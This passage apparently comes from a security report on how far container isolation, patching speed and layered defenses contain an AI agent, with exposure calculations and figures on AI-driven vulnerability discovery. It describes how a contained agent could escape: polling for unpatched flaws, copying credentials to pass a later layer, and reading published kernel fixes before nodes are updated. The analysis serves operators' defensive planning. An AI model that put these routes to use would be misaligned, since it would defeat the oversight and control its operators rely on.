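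The two samples come from different customers, and Datadog counts hosts while Wiz counts clusters. A company with one up-to-date cluster of 1,000 hosts and nine outdated clusters of three hosts each would score 97% by Datadog's method and 10% by Wiz's. The cluster is often the better unit for assessing the risk from an agent, because a small, forgotten test cluster may hold credentials for a large one. Neither figure shows whether operators installed the latest patches for a supported version, or whether they updated runc and the kernel.

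Data on patching speed covers computers of all kinds. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), which summarizes Verizon's annual study of data breaches, gives a median patching time of 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited flaws. This is a concern for anyone who relies on a virtual machine to contain an agent, because in Tenable's own data, flaws in virtualization software had the second-highest share of unfixed machines, after development tools.

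Fixes appear faster by other measures. Qualys, a security company that supplied data for the same Verizon study, found a median of nine days between detecting an exploited flaw on a machine and closing it (Mitchell, 2026, *Qualys data shows vulnerability backlog widening sharply*). eSecurity Planet's *Cloud Security Alliance Report Highlights Growing Patch Gap Risks* describes a survey of more than 900 security professionals, in which 9% said their organizations could fix a critical flaw within 24 hours and 74% said it took one to seven days. Survey answers tend to describe what a team can do when it tries, so the Verizon and Qualys measurements deserve more weight.

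Customers of a managed service may be better protected against some flaws. Google Cloud's *Security patching* says Google gets early notice of serious Kubernetes flaws and, when possible, patches all its clusters before the flaws become public. For the kernel flaws of spring 2026, though, some customers had a fixed version as soon as Google published its bulletin, while others waited more than two months.

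### An illustration: 42 days a year

Suppose, for illustration, that three flaws a year would each let an agent escape its container, and that each stays unpatched on a cluster for 14 days after disclosure. If the periods don't overlap, the cluster is exposed for 3 × 14 = 42 days, or 11.5% of the year.

| Flaws a year | Days each stays open | Days exposed | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 7.4% |
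| 3 | 14 | 42 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 21 | 63 | 17.3% |
| 3 | 43 | 129 | 35.3% |
| 6 | 14 | 84 | 23.0% |

If the flaws arrive at random, some periods will overlap, which lowers the 11.5% to about 11.1%. Three flaws a year is not an extreme assumption, since eight kernel flaws affected Google's Standard clusters between January and May 2026.

Counting from disclosure leaves out the time when only an attacker knows about the flaw. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* cites Google's finding that the mean time to exploit was minus seven days in 2025, meaning attacks began, on average, about a week before a patch. The 21-day row shows the effect of adding that week. The adjustment is rough because the average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few flaws exploited long before a patch can pull it down.

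### When two layers fail for the same reason

Operators add a second layer so that an agent has to get through both. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each of two layers is open 5% of the time. If they fail independently, both are open 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or about 22 hours a year.

If 40% of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, that cause opens both layers at once 0.40 × 5% = 2% of the time. Each layer is also open another 3% of the time for its own reasons, and those periods coincide 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of the time. Both layers are therefore open together about 2.1% of the time, or nearly eight days a year.

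The second layer cuts the exposure by a factor of 20 if the layers fail independently, but only by a factor of about 2.4 with the shared cause. A third layer with the same weakness would hardly help, because the 2% from the shared cause would remain however many such layers the operator added.

The cases include several shared causes of failure. runc applied both the AppArmor and the SELinux labels, so one flaw in runc let an attacker bypass either. Several of Hugging Face's clusters accepted the same connector credential. A team that is slow to update its kernels is probably slow to update runc too, so its patching routine is also a shared cause.

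Two layers that depend on the same software can still fail separately much of the time. The kernel enforces seccomp, yet seccomp probably protected Autopilot clusters from four of the 2026 kernel flaws by stopping containers from reaching the faulty code. An operator comparing two layers therefore has to identify which failures would breach both.

### What cheap retries change

The 11.5% is the chance that a cluster is exposed at one random moment, so it fits an attacker who tries only once. Automated attackers on the internet already try more than once, since Wiz found that new clusters on Microsoft's managed service faced a first attack attempt within 18 minutes. An agent inside the cluster can check for exposure every hour for as long as it runs.

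Such an agent is exposed if a flaw is open at any time during its run. With the same three flaws, arriving at random and staying open for 14 days, an agent that runs for 30 days has about a 32% chance of being exposed to at least one. Halving the patching time to seven days lowers that chance only to about 27%. Replacing the agent every day lowers the chance for each agent to about 12%, but this doesn't make the cluster any safer if each new agent continues from the previous one's notes.

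Retrying also reduces the protection gained from combining layers, even independent ones. The 0.25% figure assumes that both layers must be open at the same moment. But an agent that gets through the outer layer in March and copies a database password can wait until the inner layer opens in September, unless someone has changed the password. The operator can prevent this by rebuilding nodes and replacing credentials often enough that access gained at one layer expires before the next one opens.

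Each failed attempt also gives monitoring another chance to detect the agent, but detection helps only if the alert reaches someone in time, and at Hugging Face it did not.

### AI on both sides of the patch

AI models have made software flaws much easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partners use Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects had found 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the more serious ones and confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws (The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude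 Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026)).

Fixes are coming much more slowly. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings from Anthropic itself by November, with 217 marked as fixed. Since September, the company had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

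The figure of 217 is almost certainly too low. Anthropic had said that some maintainers patch without an advisory, and Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. VulnCheck points out that more findings were duplicates than were fixed, and that the maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Sorting such reports leaves maintainers less time to write patches. Still, neither set of numbers seems to show that fixing has kept pace with finding.

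Patching has gone better where a company controls its own code. Anthropic reported that customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly without waiting for volunteers. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, moved to a two-week cycle for its stable updates in September because AI was finding so many bugs (Slashdot, *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs*, 2026). SC Media reported that Jan Schaumann of Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, has suggested updating every machine weekly instead of reviewing each kernel CVE, though he acknowledged that testing and contracts make this hard for large organizations.

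In the illustration above, if the number of disclosed flaws doubled, operators would have to halve the time each stays open to keep the exposure at 42 days. More discovery should eventually make clusters safer, since every flaw that developers fix was already there for an agent to find. VulnCheck has so far identified only two of Anthropic's 442 CVEs as exploited in attacks.

Publishing a kernel fix also helps attackers until the fix reaches the nodes. They had four weeks to notice the Copy Fail repair before most operators heard of the flaw. Few people will read all of the more than 1,500 CVE fixes in a single kernel release to see which ones matter for a container, but an agent can.
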